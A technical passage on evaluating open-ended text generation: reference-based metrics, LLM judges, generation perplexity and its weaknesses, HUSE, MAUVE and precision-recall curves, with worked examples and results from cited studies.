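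In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested matching metrics more directly by using them to train models. They first trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 60,000 reference answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3. Each model then wrote five new answers to every instruction, a scorer picked the best and the worst, and further training made answers like the best one more likely. Only the scorer changed between runs. The table shows results on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4's.

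| Scorer in the second stage | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (first stage only) | 53.9 | 48.8 |
| ROUGE | 56.4 | 50.9 |
| BERTScore | 58.8 | 55.3 |
| LLM judge without a reference | 67.5 | 65.1 |
| LLM judge with a reference | 73.1 | 70.0 |

Matching the reference helped a little, but using the model itself as a judge, without showing it the reference, helped much more. The benchmark also relies on an LLM judge, so some of that advantage may reflect preferences that language models share. Shi and colleagues also cite evidence for matching, a 2025 paper by Chang and colleagues whose title calls BLEU "a surprisingly effective reward" for training models to follow instructions. However, many instructions ask for facts or a particular format, and good answers to those overlap more than good stories do.

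### Collecting more references

One remedy is to collect more than one reference. Gupta and colleagues had crowd workers write four more replies for each of the 6,740 conversation openings in the DailyDialog test set. In a sample, raters found 92% of the new replies appropriate, compared with 95% of the originals. The researchers then scored each chatbot reply against whichever of the five references it matched best.

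As a check on the scores, five workers rated each reply that four chatbots and a person gave to 100 conversation openings. Every metric agreed better with these ratings when it used five references.

| Metric | Spearman correlation, one reference | Spearman correlation, five references |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, up to 2-grams | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| METEOR | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Similarity of average word embeddings | 0.03 | 0.12 |

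In one conversation, a diner asks for the check and a chatbot offers to bring it right away. Raters gave the reply 5 out of 5, but its 2-gram BLEU score was 0.03 because the original reference was a question about the meal. The score rose to 0.33 with new references, one of which was a promise to be right back with the check.

More references also corrected the ranking of people and machines. Across the whole test set, human replies had a lower 2-gram BLEU score than three of the four chatbots with one reference (0.051, against 0.066 for the best chatbot). With several references, human replies came first, at 0.164 against 0.106. This is strong evidence that some of the chatbots' advantage came from having only one reference. Gupta and colleagues note, however, that extra references also raise the scores of dull replies.

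Agreement with the ratings rose steeply up to three to five references, then slowly, and stopped rising at about eight. The correlations were still weak at the plateau, and with five references, no metric's correlation exceeded 0.28. Gupta and colleagues' conclusion that four to eight references cover the possible replies sufficiently is therefore too strong. The plateau shows that further references of this kind add little to these metrics, which may still miss many good replies.

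### How many references a task needs

A simple model shows why the number of references has to grow with the freedom of the task. Suppose an input has K equally likely kinds of good output, and a metric recognizes an output as good only if at least one reference is of the same kind. With n references from independent writers, the chance of this is

1 − (1 − 1/K)ⁿ

If there are K equally likely kinds of good output, recognizing 90% of good outputs takes about 2.3K references. The entropy over kinds is log₂ K bits, so each additional bit doubles the number of references needed.

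| Kinds of good output | Entropy in bits | References needed to recognize 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 8 | 3 | 18 |
| 64 | 6 | 147 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 2,357 |

Ten independent choices between two options, such as whether the hero lies or whether the letter arrives, allow 1,024 possible stories. Even a short story involves many more than ten choices.

Real metrics give partial credit for partial matches, so they need fewer references than the model predicts. But real replies aren't equally likely, so a handful of references will usually include the common ones and miss the unusual ones. As a result, good but unusual replies lose points.

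Under this model, a fixed number of references can be enough for some inputs and too few for others. Gupta and colleagues point out that "Would you like to dance?" has fewer possible answers than "What did you do yesterday?", and suggest collecting more references for the more open questions. This would use a budget better, but most of the money would go to the inputs where each additional reference covers the smallest share of the good answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends BLEU only when a developer has several diverse references and the task allows little variety in its outputs, which rules out story writing however many references the developer buys.

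### References as guidance for a judge

An LLM judge can use a reference without requiring the output to resemble it. The reference can show what a competent answer looks like or supply facts the judge lacks, which is the strongest argument for keeping references in open-ended tasks.

Shi and colleagues tested 11 openly available models as judges on five datasets in which people had chosen the better of two outputs. GPT-4o wrote most of the references. Without a reference, the judges agreed with people 73.7% of the time. Adding a reference to an existing prompt without much guidance raised agreement only to 74.0%. With a reference and detailed instructions on how to use it, agreement was 79.1%. When the judges were told to pick the output more similar to the reference, agreement was 77.7%, so even plain matching worked well on these tasks when a language model did it.

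Weaker judges gained most. Mistral-7B went from 61.2% to 69.6%, while Llama-3.1-70B, already the best judge, went from 85.6% to 85.9%. This fits the idea that a reference mainly supplies knowledge. The training experiment also fits this idea, because references helped both models substantially on coding and mathematics, but only Llama gained much on creative tasks.

*HREF* (2024), a benchmark with 4,258 instructions in 11 categories, found that using human-written responses as references improved agreement between automatic and human judgements by up to 3.2%. The benchmark uses the most reliable evaluation set-up for each category, rather than a reference in every category.

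The one-to-many problem can also arise when an LLM judge compares outputs with a reference. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) reports that LLM judges often penalize valid solutions that differ from the reference and favor answers that share its structure or key words. Prompts can encourage this. The most successful prompt that Shi and colleagues used tells the judge to discourage content beyond the reference. That is sensible for a factual question, where additional material is often padding or error, but it would penalize invention in a story.

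### Task-specific checklists

Developers can also replace the reference with a checklist, or rubric, of what every good output must do. For the emergency call, the list might require the reply to respond to the break-in and help the operator or the caller deal with it. All four of the operator's replies pass, and "When was the wedding?" fails. One list can cover outputs that have nothing else in common, so it doesn't have to double in length with each bit of freedom. A reference answer can help developers write the list.

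A checklist covers only what its writer thought of. *Curse of Knowledge* warns that judges with a rubric tend to overlook qualities the rubric leaves out and give similar scores on criteria that should be independent. The risk is smallest when the requirements account for most of what makes an output good, as in a reply to an emergency call or a summary that must mention certain facts. A checklist for a story can require that the characters keep their names and that the plot follows from the prompt, but two stories can satisfy every item while readers find one moving and the other tedious.

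## Scoring texts one at a time, without a reference

Developers can avoid writing a reference or a checklist for every new prompt by scoring each output on its own and averaging the scores. The scorer may be a person, an LLM judge or a formula, and the most common formula is generation perplexity.

### Generation perplexity

*Perplexity* measures how badly a language model predicts a text. If a text has n tokens and the model gives it probability p, its perplexity is (1/p)^(1/n). In Jurafsky and Martin's toy example, the two-token continuation "all the" has a probability of 0.34, so its perplexity is √(1/0.34), or about 1.7. "All your" has a probability of 0.075 and a perplexity of about 3.7. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens at every step.

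Researchers use this number in two ways that are easy to confuse:

| | Who writes the text | Which model supplies the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Test-set perplexity | People | The model under test |
| Generation perplexity | The model under test | A second, fixed model, usually GPT-2 Large |

Test-set perplexity shows whether a model expects what people write. Generation perplexity shows whether GPT-2 Large expects what the model writes.

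Generation perplexity is popular for *diffusion language models*, which fill in many positions of a text at once over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. Such a model can reach the same text by a vast number of routes, so it is infeasible to compute the exact probability it gives a human text, and therefore its exact test-set perplexity. Generation perplexity avoids this problem because it needs only samples of the model's output. It still features prominently in results. For example, *Gumbel Distillation for Parallel Text Generation* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a 10.5% improvement in generation perplexity alongside a 30.0% improvement in MAUVE.

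### Why a system can improve its score by losing variety

Let Q be the distribution of the system under test, R that of the scoring model, and L the number of tokens in each text. A text x contributes −log R(x) to the score, which splits into two parts:

−log R(x) = −log Q(x) + log [Q(x) / R(x)]

Averaging over the system's own outputs turns the first part into the entropy of Q. It turns the second into a *KL divergence*, written KL(Q‖R), which measures how badly R stands in for Q and is zero only when the two are equal. Therefore

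L × log(generation perplexity) = H(Q) + KL(Q‖R)

The same steps for test-set perplexity, with human text P and a model that uses ancestral sampling, give

L × log(test-set perplexity) = H(P) + KL(P‖Q)

The entropy of human text, H(P), is the same for every model, so a lower test-set perplexity always means a closer fit to human text. But the entropy of generated text, H(Q), varies by model, so a model can lower its generation perplexity just by producing less varied text.

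In this invented example, there are four possible texts, each one token long, and the scoring model gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The logarithms are natural, so entropy is measured in *nats*, each about 1.44 bits.

| System | H(Q) | KL(Q‖R) | Sum | Generation perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the scoring model's probabilities | 1.28 | 0 | 1.28 | 3.60 |
| Alternates between the two likeliest texts | 0.69 | 0.37 | 1.06 | 2.89 |
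| Always writes the likeliest text | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.50 |

The system that perfectly matches the scoring model, GPT-2 Large, gets the worst score, and the one that repeats a single text gets the best. Even a system that matches GPT-2 Large perfectly would not necessarily match human writing.

Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Generative Frontiers*, use this formula to explain why rankings by generation perplexity are unstable. If the KL divergence stays fixed, lowering the entropy by 0.3 nats per token cuts the perplexity by 26%. A developer can lower the entropy by reducing the *temperature*, t. Sampling at temperature t means raising each next-token probability to the power 1/t and rescaling the results, so values of t below 1 favor likely tokens. Pynadath and colleagues changed the temperatures of three diffusion models by at most 0.1 each and got entirely different rankings, though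 the generated text showed no obvious sign of degeneration.

Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported*, cut the perplexity of the diffusion model MDLM from 107.1 to 21.8 without retraining it, by lowering the temperature to 0.9 and using coarser random numbers. Both changes make the model sample rare tokens less often.

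### Any average of per-text scores has the same weakness

The problem is not specific to perplexity. Let s(x) be any score for a single text. A system's average score is

Σ Q(x) s(x) ≤ max s(x)

because a weighted average can't exceed its largest member. The system reaches the maximum by always writing a text with the highest score. If a system writes ten stories that readers rate between 3.1 and 4.6 out of 5, a second system that writes only the 4.6 story will get a higher average. For tasks with prompts, the argument applies to each prompt separately, so the best-scoring system gives everyone who asks for the same thing the same answer.

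The defect remains whether s(x) comes from GPT-2 Large, a panel of readers or the best available LLM judge. Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019) explain in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* why careful readers miss it. If people write many different sentences and a model always produces the same one of them, a reader who sees that sentence has no reason to suspect a machine.

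Holtzman and colleagues judge generated text by how close its perplexity is to that of human text, rather than by how low it is. Under GPT-2 Large, human text had a perplexity of 12.38. The model's own output had a perplexity of 1.48 with beam search, 22.73 with ancestral sampling and 13.13 with nucleus sampling at p = 0.95. This criterion correctly rejects the repetitive loops that beam search produces, but a system that repeats one text with a perplexity of 12.38 would meet it exactly.

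Adding a second per-text score doesn't help much either. Amin and colleagues prove that a system can reach the best possible trade-off between any two such scores with at most two distinct texts. If each text is a point, with one score on each axis, a system's pair of averages lies within the smallest convex polygon containing all the points. The best trade-offs lie on the polygon's edges, and each edge joins two texts. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Open CDLM*, add that three texts of equal length are enough to reproduce any system's average log perplexity and average word variety exactly, since every point in the polygon lies in a triangle with texts at its corners.

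They also tried this with real text. From 512 web passages, they picked one that was both predictable and varied in vocabulary, and copied it 512 times. The original passages had a perplexity of 15.14, and the copies 6.43. The copies also scored better on word variety.

A system's perplexity can be low because it has lost variety or because it has learned to write better, and the scores can't distinguish the two.

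### Four samplers that need no training

In *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, Franca and Tong (2026) built four programs that use simple word counts, with no neural network or training, to generate nonsense texts of 1,024 tokens each.

- *Top-64* draws every token independently from the 64 most frequent tokens in the training data, in proportion to their frequency.
- *Mirror-5000* draws the first half of a text in the same way from the 5,000 most frequent tokens, and then copies it as the second half.
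- *Periodic-400* lists the 400 most frequent tokens in order of frequency and repeats the list until the text is full. It begins ", the. to of and a in that" and produces the same text every time.
- *Phrase bank* strings together random five-token phrases from the 5,000 most frequent ones.

The table compares them with real text from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and with four of the twelve trained models that Franca and Tong tested. Within-text entropy measures how evenly a text spreads its tokens over its vocabulary. Self-BLEU measures how similar a system's texts are to one another.

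| Source | Generation perplexity | Within-text entropy (nats) | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real web text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 0.050 |
| CoBit-M (diffusion) | 19.3 | 5.39 | 0.545 |
| Plaid (diffusion) | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.051 |
| Left-to-right language model | 35.3 | 5.58 | 0.047 |
| MDLM (diffusion) | 110.5 | 5.64 | 0.044 |
| Periodic-400 | 19.6 | 5.93 | 1.000 |
| Mirror-5000 | 40.8 | 5.20 | 0.053 |
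| Phrase bank | 60.7 | 4.63 | 0.276 |
| Top-64 | 99.9 | 3.78 | 0.144 |

Periodic-400 has a better perplexity than eleven of the twelve trained models. Its list is hard to predict the first time, but GPT-2 Large can predict the repetitions from the earlier text. Lists of other lengths did even better, with perplexities between 4.73 and 7.14 at a word variety typical of trained models. On LM1B, a collection of news sentences, a list of 64 tokens scored 29.4, compared with 56.9 for real text. MAUVE, which compares whole collections, gave all four samplers at most 0.010 out of 1.

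A developer who looked at one output from Periodic-400 would reject the model. The experiment still matters because papers often rank models by differences in perplexity much smaller than the gap between Periodic-400 and most trained models.

### What LLM judges and people preferred

Franca and Tong then showed pairs of texts to four LLM judges and asked which was better written. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and could also call both texts good or both bad, which counted as a tie. They converted the results into *Elo ratings*, the system used for chess players, which rests on the same assumption as the Bradley–Terry model. Ratings start at 1500, and the expected win rate is 64% with a 100-point lead and 91% with a 400-point lead.

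Nine people compared the trained models and real text, but not the samplers. They saw only the first 35 words of each text.

| Source | Nemotron-3-Ultra | DeepSeek | GPT-5.4 Nano | MiniMax-M3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real web text | 2553 | 2091 | 1835 | 1699 | 1555 |
| Plaid | 2026 | 1761 | 1767 | 1532 | 1594 |
| ELF-M (diffusion) | 1817 | 1536 | 1667 | 1488 | 1628 |
| CoBit-M | 1691 | 1527 | 1516 | 1489 | 1459 |
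| Left-to-right language model | 1681 | 1555 | 1626 | 1478 | 1511 |
| Phrase bank | 1294 | 1343 | 1404 | 1469 | – |
| Mirror-5000 | 727 | 1220 | 1337 | 1482 | – |
| Top-64 | 709 | 1258 | 1216 | 1503 | – |
| Periodic-400 | 679 | 1271 | 1279 | 1483 | – |

Three of the four judges placed every sampler below every trained model. The exception, MiniMax-M3, scored 93% of its comparisons as ties, nearly always because it rated both texts bad, so its ratings mean little. Nemotron had the fewest ties, at 22%.

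LLM judges are therefore much better than perplexity at recognizing incoherent text. But they still score one text at a time, and Nemotron ranked CoBit-M third among the twelve trained models even though CoBit-M's outputs are very similar to one another.

People rated ELF-M and Plaid above real text, but this is weak evidence that either model writes better than people. The leads of 73 and 39 points correspond to expected win rates of 60% and 56%, and each source took part in only 41 to 49 comparisons, so chance alone could easily produce such gaps. People also read only short openings, which leave out most of what goes wrong in a long text. Nemotron's ratings of the full texts imply that real text would beat Plaid about 95% of the time.

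Perplexity carries some information about fluency. Its ranking of the twelve trained models had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with Nemotron's, but the correlation fell to 0.46 when Franca and Tong included the four samplers.

### Checks for lost variety

Researchers usually report perplexity together with one or more checks for repetition. Each catches some failures and misses others.

**Within-text entropy** is the entropy of a text's token frequencies. It detects a text that gets stuck on a few words but misses Periodic-400, whose 400 tokens occur almost equally often and give an entropy close to log 400, or 5.99. It also ignores word order and can't detect when two texts are identical. Jiang and colleagues matched the entropy of real text by mixing 205 texts that repeat themselves with 307 texts stitched together from unrelated passages. The average matched because the first group's entropy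 was too low and the second's too high, while the perplexity fell by 25%.

Pynadath and colleagues use the same two numbers more carefully. They run each model at many temperatures, plot perplexity against within-text entropy as a curve, and compare models at equal entropy. By the formula above, the model with the lower perplexity then has the lower KL divergence from the scoring model. This removes the effect of an arbitrary temperature setting, but it assumes that within-text entropy ranks systems in the same order as H(Q). They defend this assumption by arguing that within-text entropy is roughly an upper limit on H(Q). But an upper limit doesn't determine the order. Periodic-400, for example, has the highest within-text entropy in the table and an H(Q) of zero.

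**Self-BLEU** scores each text with BLEU, using the system's other texts as the references, so a high score is bad. It gives Periodic-400 the worst possible value and also flags CoBit-M. But Mirror-5000, which draws new tokens for every text, scores 0.053, close to the 0.050 for real text. Like BLEU, Self-BLEU does not measure meaning, so a system that told one story in many wordings could pass.

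**Position-wise entropy** measures how much the token at a given position, such as the tenth, varies across texts, averaged over all positions. Periodic-400 has the same token at each position in every text, so its position-wise entropy is zero. Franca and Tong show that dividing the perplexity by e raised to this entropy removes the reward for repeating one text.

This correction would be exact if positions were independent. Suppose a system writes two letters, each A or B with equal probability. If it chooses them independently, there are four possible texts and 2 bits of entropy. If the second letter copies the first, there are two possible texts and 1 bit. The entropy at each position is 1 bit in both cases. Mirror-5000's copied half therefore counts as varied although it adds nothing new, and its corrected score is better than that of every trained diffusion model in the benchmark.

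Estimating H(Q) directly would solve the problem, but it isn't feasible. In a sample of 1,024 long texts, practically all are different, so the estimate from their frequencies is about log 1,024 whether the system can write a million texts or many billions.

### Showing a judge several texts at once

Amin and colleagues' method, GroupEval, avoids the limits of per-text scores by giving an LLM judge eight outputs from the same system. The judge rates the quality of each text and sorts the texts into groups with meaningfully different content. The diversity score is the entropy of the group sizes, scaled to run from 0 to 10. One group of eight texts scores 0, two groups of four score 3.3, and eight groups of one score 10.

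The judge's ratings sometimes contradict perplexity. DiDi-Instruct, a diffusion model trained to write in few rounds, had a perplexity 1.5 to 4.7 times lower than MDLM's in all eight comparisons. The judge rated MDLM's quality higher in seven and tied the two in the eighth, and it rated MDLM more diverse in all eight. Amin and colleagues noticed that DiDi-Instruct often repeats passages, which makes its text predictable.

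With MDLM's changed sampling, however, perplexity and GroupEval's scores both improved. Perplexity fell from 107.1 to 21.8, while quality rose from 5.15 to 5.47 and diversity from 8.07 to 8.75. Within-text entropy also fell, so a researcher who treated that as a warning would have rejected a better system.

GroupEval's scores depend on what the judge counts as different. Eight texts are also a small sample, so a system that can write 100 kinds of text and one that can write 10,000 would both score close to 10.

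### HUSE: combining human ratings with the model's probabilities

Hashimoto and colleagues introduced another metric in 2019, HUSE (Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation), which measures how well a classifier can tell human sentences from machine sentences. In an equal mixture of the two, the best possible classifier needs only two numbers for each sentence: the probability that people write it, P(x), and the probability that the model writes it, Q(x). It guesses "human" when P(x) is larger. Twice its error rate is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they have no sentences in common.

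The model supplies Q(x), but nobody knows P(x). Hashimoto and colleagues therefore asked 20 crowd workers to rate how typical each sentence was and used the average in place of P(x). On Reddit comments, these averages correlated at 0.92 with how often the sentences occurred.

HUSE is computed from 100 human and 100 machine sentences per task, each plotted by its typicality rating and its log probability per word under the model. A classifier labels each sentence as human or machine according to its 16 nearest neighbors, and HUSE is twice the classifier's error rate. Running the classifier on the ratings alone gives a quality score, HUSE-Q. The drop from HUSE-Q to HUSE, which also uses the model's probabilities, shows how much variety is missing. The diversity score, HUSE-D, is 1 minus that drop.

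| Task and temperature | HUSE-Q (quality) | HUSE-D (diversity) | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines, 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| Headlines, 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Chit-chat, 1.0 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Chit-chat, 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Lowering the temperature greatly improved the system's ratings, but HUSE shows that it also made the system easier to tell apart from people, because the system almost never produces many of the sentences they write. For example, raters found the human headline "NFL's Bills shake up front office" as typical as the machine's headline for the same article, but the model gave the human one a very low probability because "front office" is an unusual way to refer to a team's president and general manager.

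HUSE fails for nucleus sampling and other decoding algorithms that discard unlikely tokens. A text has zero probability if any of its tokens falls outside the permitted set, and human writers regularly choose such tokens. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) checked fiction, news and Wikipedia articles against five open models. Nucleus sampling ruled out 8.0% of the human-chosen tokens at p = 0.9 and 3.9% at p = 0.95. If these exclusions were independent, a human text of 100 tokens would have about a 0.02% chance of remaining possible at p = 0.9 and about a 2% chance at p = 0.95.

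Nearly every human text then has a probability of zero while every machine text has a positive one, so the classifier hardly ever errs. Holtzman and colleagues found HUSE scores near 0 for nucleus sampling, although people preferred its output. They worked around this by mixing in the model's full distribution with a weight of 0.1 when they generated the test texts. The mixture scored 0.97, compared with 0.67 for ancestral sampling, but the 0.97 doesn't measure plain nucleus sampling, which is what people would actually use.

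HUSE also requires the model's probabilities, which rules out most diffusion models, and 20 ratings for each of 200 texts per system. A more basic problem is that HUSE doesn't count near matches. The zero scores are correct in the narrow sense that a system with nucleus sampling can't produce most human texts word for word, but such a system may still produce texts that differ from them by only a word or two.

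## Two kinds of error and the divergence curve

A system can fail to match human writing in two ways. It may produce too much text that people rarely write, such as a story that repeats one sentence for a page, or it may rarely produce text that people do write. Pillutla and colleagues call these *Type I* and *Type II* errors, after the statistical terms for false positives and false negatives. MAUVE can detect both from samples of text alone and, unlike HUSE, still works when a system gives some texts zero probability.

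In practice, MAUVE estimates P and Q by sorting sample texts into categories. The math is easier to follow with known probabilities, so suppose every story belongs to one of three categories: it ends happily, it ends sadly, or it is nonsense. People write happy and sad endings equally often and never write nonsense. System A writes only happy endings. System B writes nonsense half the time and otherwise writes happy and sad endings equally often. System C writes both endings, but far more happy ones than sad ones.

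### KL divergence in two directions

The perplexity formula used a *KL divergence* to compare a system with a scoring model. With human writing in place of the scoring model, it is

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) log [Q(x) / P(x)]

The sum runs over all texts (here, all categories), and the logarithm is natural. The ratio shows how many times likelier the system is than people to produce x. Weighting by Q(x) averages the logarithm of this ratio over the system's own output. For system C,

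KL(Q‖P) = 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 ≈ 0.37

Swapping P and Q averages over human writing instead and gives a different number, 0.51.

| Source | Happy | Sad | Nonsense | KL(Q‖P) | KL(P‖Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| System A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | ∞ |
| System B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | ∞ | 0.69 |
| System C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.51 |

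KL(Q‖P) is large when the system often writes something that people rarely write, so it captures Type I error. KL(P‖Q) is large when people often write something that the system rarely writes, so it captures Type II error.

The separation is not perfect. System A never writes anything that a person wouldn't, yet its KL(Q‖P) is log 2, or 0.69, because it writes happy endings twice as often as people do. KL(Q‖P) penalizes dropping kinds of text only slightly, though Franca and Tong say it doesn't penalize this at all. A system that dropped 90% of human writing and reproduced the rest in the right proportions would have a KL(Q‖P) of log 10, or 2.3, whereas giving any probability to a text that people never write makes it infinite.

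Truncated sampling normally makes KL(P‖Q) infinite, which is a practical problem. In the earlier example, nucleus sampling could never produce "So long and thanks for that". If people write that phrase once in a billion texts, its term in KL(P‖Q) is 10⁻⁹ × log(10⁻⁹/0), which is infinite. An excellent system and a terrible one would both score infinity if each ruled out one human text. Test-set perplexity has the same problem because it rises with KL(P‖Q).

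One workaround is to add a small constant to every probability before computing perplexity. Pillutla and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. The smoothed perplexity was better (lower) for ancestral sampling (11.4) than for nucleus sampling (13.7), although readers preferred text from nucleus sampling.

### Comparing both distributions with a mixture

MAUVE avoids infinite values by comparing P and Q with a mixture of the two instead of with each other:

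R = λP + (1 − λ)Q

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, and a text drawn from R is a human text with probability λ and a machine text otherwise. This R is different from the scoring model R in the perplexity formula.

R gives some probability to everything that either source writes. Since R(x) is at least λP(x), the ratio P(x)/R(x) is at most 1/λ, and KL(P‖R) is at most log(1/λ). Similarly, KL(Q‖R) is at most log[1/(1 − λ)]. Pillutla and colleagues use KL(Q‖R) as a soft version of Type I error and KL(P‖R) as a soft version of Type II error.

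R could in principle be any distribution that covers both P and Q, but no other choice is closer to both than a mixture. To see this, take any other distribution S and write log(P/S) as log(P/R) + log(R/S), and do the same for Q. Weighting the two divergences by λ and 1 − λ then gives

λ KL(P‖S) + (1 − λ) KL(Q‖S) = λ KL(P‖R) + (1 − λ) KL(Q‖R) + KL(R‖S)

The last term is positive unless S equals R, so any other S has a larger weighted total than R. It therefore can't have a smaller divergence than R from both P and Q.

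### The curve and the area under it

No single value of λ is the obvious choice, so MAUVE uses all of them. Each λ gives one point,

(exp[−c KL(Q‖R)], exp[−c KL(P‖R)])

where c is a positive constant that Pillutla and colleagues set to 5. The exponential turns a divergence of 0 into 1 and a very large divergence into a number near 0, so every point lies in a square with sides of length 1. The points form the *divergence curve*, and MAUVE is the area under it. Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models*, close off the area by adding the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1) to the curve.

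For system C, P = (0.5, 0.5) and Q = (0.9, 0.1). At λ = 0.5, the mixture is (0.7, 0.3), and

KL(P‖R) = 0.5 × log(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.3) ≈ 0.087

KL(Q‖R) = 0.9 × log(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.3) ≈ 0.116

The point is (e^(−0.58), e^(−0.44)), or about (0.56, 0.65). The table adds four other values of λ, including the two limits.

| λ | R | KL(Q‖R) | KL(P‖R) | Point on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
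| 0 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0 | 0.511 | (1, 0.08) |
| 0.25 | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.037 | 0.223 | (0.83, 0.33) |
| 0.5 | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.116 | 0.087 | (0.56, 0.65) |
| 0.75 | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.226 | 0.020 | (0.32, 0.90) |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.368 | 0 | (0.16, 1) |

Connecting these points with straight lines gives an estimate of the area. The strip to the left of 0.16 has height 1 and contributes 0.16. The four strips between neighboring points contribute 0.16, 0.18, 0.13 and 0.03. The total is about 0.66, and a finer grid of λ values gives 0.67.

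The middle of the curve does not reliably show which error is larger. At λ = 0.5, system C's soft Type I error (0.116) exceeds its soft Type II error (0.087), although the full divergences have the opposite order (0.37 and 0.51). The ends of the curve are more informative because R equals Q at one end and P at the other. At the right edge of the square, the curve's height is exp[−c KL(P‖Q)], which is zero if the system gives zero probability to any text that humans write.

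### The lowest possible score

MAUVE is 1 only when P and Q are equal, but it never reaches 0. Suppose P and Q have no category in common. Then R(x) = λP(x) for everything that people write, so KL(P‖R) is exactly log(1/λ), and KL(Q‖R) is exactly log[1/(1 − λ)]. The points on the curve are ((1 − λ)^c, λ^c), and the area under it is

∫₀¹ λ^c × c(1 − λ)^(c−1) dλ = (c!)² / (2c)!

For c = 5, this is 14,400/3,628,800 = 1/252, or about 0.004. No system can score lower, because both divergences are at their upper limits for every λ.

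This explains why the same tiny scores recur in published results. In Franca and Tong's tests, Top-64 and Periodic-400 scored 0.004 on web text, and all four nonsense generators scored 0.004 on news sentences. In the 2021 paper, greedy decoding scored 0.005 on stories and on news articles, where it did so with all three sizes of the news-writing model Grover.

MAUVE can't rank systems that have reached this minimum. Franca and Tong also computed the energy distance, another measure of the gap between two collections, which was about three times as large for Top-64 (84.3) as for Periodic-400 (28.6).

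A similar calculation shows how quickly scores fall. Suppose P and Q are identical except for a share m of the probability, where they don't overlap. The system misses that share of human writing and produces something else in its place. Both divergences are m times what they would be with no overlap at all, so the area formula applies with cm in place of c.

| Share of probability with no overlap (m) | MAUVE with c = 5 |
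|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1/2 = 0.500 |
| 0.4 | 1/6 ≈ 0.167 |
| 0.6 | 1/20 = 0.050 |
| 0.8 | 1/70 ≈ 0.014 |
| 1 | 1/252 ≈ 0.004 |

A system whose distribution exactly matches that of human text on 80% of the probability mass therefore scores only 0.5, so a MAUVE score is not the percentage of a system's text that is human-like.

### Relation to Jensen–Shannon divergence

The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* is an older symmetric measure that uses only the equal mixture:

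JS = ½ KL(P‖R) + ½ KL(Q‖R), with λ = ½

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) for system C is 0.10. The corresponding point on the divergence curve is the corner of a rectangle with area exp(−2c JS), which is 0.36 here. The rectangle always fits under the curve, so a small JS guarantees a high MAUVE score.

Pillutla, Liu and colleagues also define a *frontier integral*, which averages the divergences over all values of λ instead of converting them into an area:

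2 ∫₀¹ [λ KL(P‖R) + (1 − λ) KL(Q‖R)] dλ

It needs no constant c, and it is 0 when the distributions are equal and 1 when they have nothing in common. System C's value is 0.14. In their experiments, the area, the frontier integral and the Jensen–Shannon divergence ranked text generators identically, so the choice among them is mostly a matter of convenience. In *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the frontier integral instead of the MAUVE score for comparison with other distances, which are also zero for a perfect match.

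### Precision and recall for image generators

Such curves come from research on generative models, mainly image generators. The standard score for images was the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, which measures the distance between real and generated images using the means and covariances of their embeddings. Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, objected that one number can't show how a generator fails. They compared two generators of handwritten digits that had similar FIDs, one of which drew realistic digits but only some of the ten, while the other drew all ten badly.

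They split each distribution into a shared part μ and a remainder:

P = βμ + (1 − β)ν_P and Q = αμ + (1 − α)ν_Q

Here α is the *precision*, the share of the system's output that belongs to the common part, and β is the *recall*, the share of human or real data that belongs to it. System A has a precision of 1 and a recall of at most 0.5. System B has a recall of 1 and a precision of at most 0.5.

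System C's precision and recall depend on the choice of μ. If all of its output counts as shared, its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.56. If all human writing counts as shared, its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.2. A choice in between gives 0.6 for both. The curve of all such pairs describes the system without an arbitrary choice of which part to call shared.

To test the idea, Sajjadi and colleagues used photographs of five kinds of object as the real data. They compared these with two other collections, one missing a kind and one with a sixth kind added. The two collections had similar FIDs but very different curves, with the first losing recall and the second losing precision. In a similar test on text, recall rose as the comparison collection included more of the real data's classes.

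Simon, Webster and Rabin (2019), in *Revisiting Precision and Recall Definition for Generative Model Evaluation*, connected these curves to the Type I and Type II error rates of a classifier for distinguishing real samples from generated ones. Djolonga, Lucic and colleagues (2019), in *Precision-Recall Curves Using Information Divergence Frontiers*, then found a common framework. They compare P and Q with a third distribution, which either covers everything in both or stays within their overlap, and measure the gaps with Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL divergence. MAUVE uses KL divergence and a third distribution that covers both. The precision–recall curve uses one that stays within the overlap, together with the largest divergence in the family, which depends only on the largest probability ratio.

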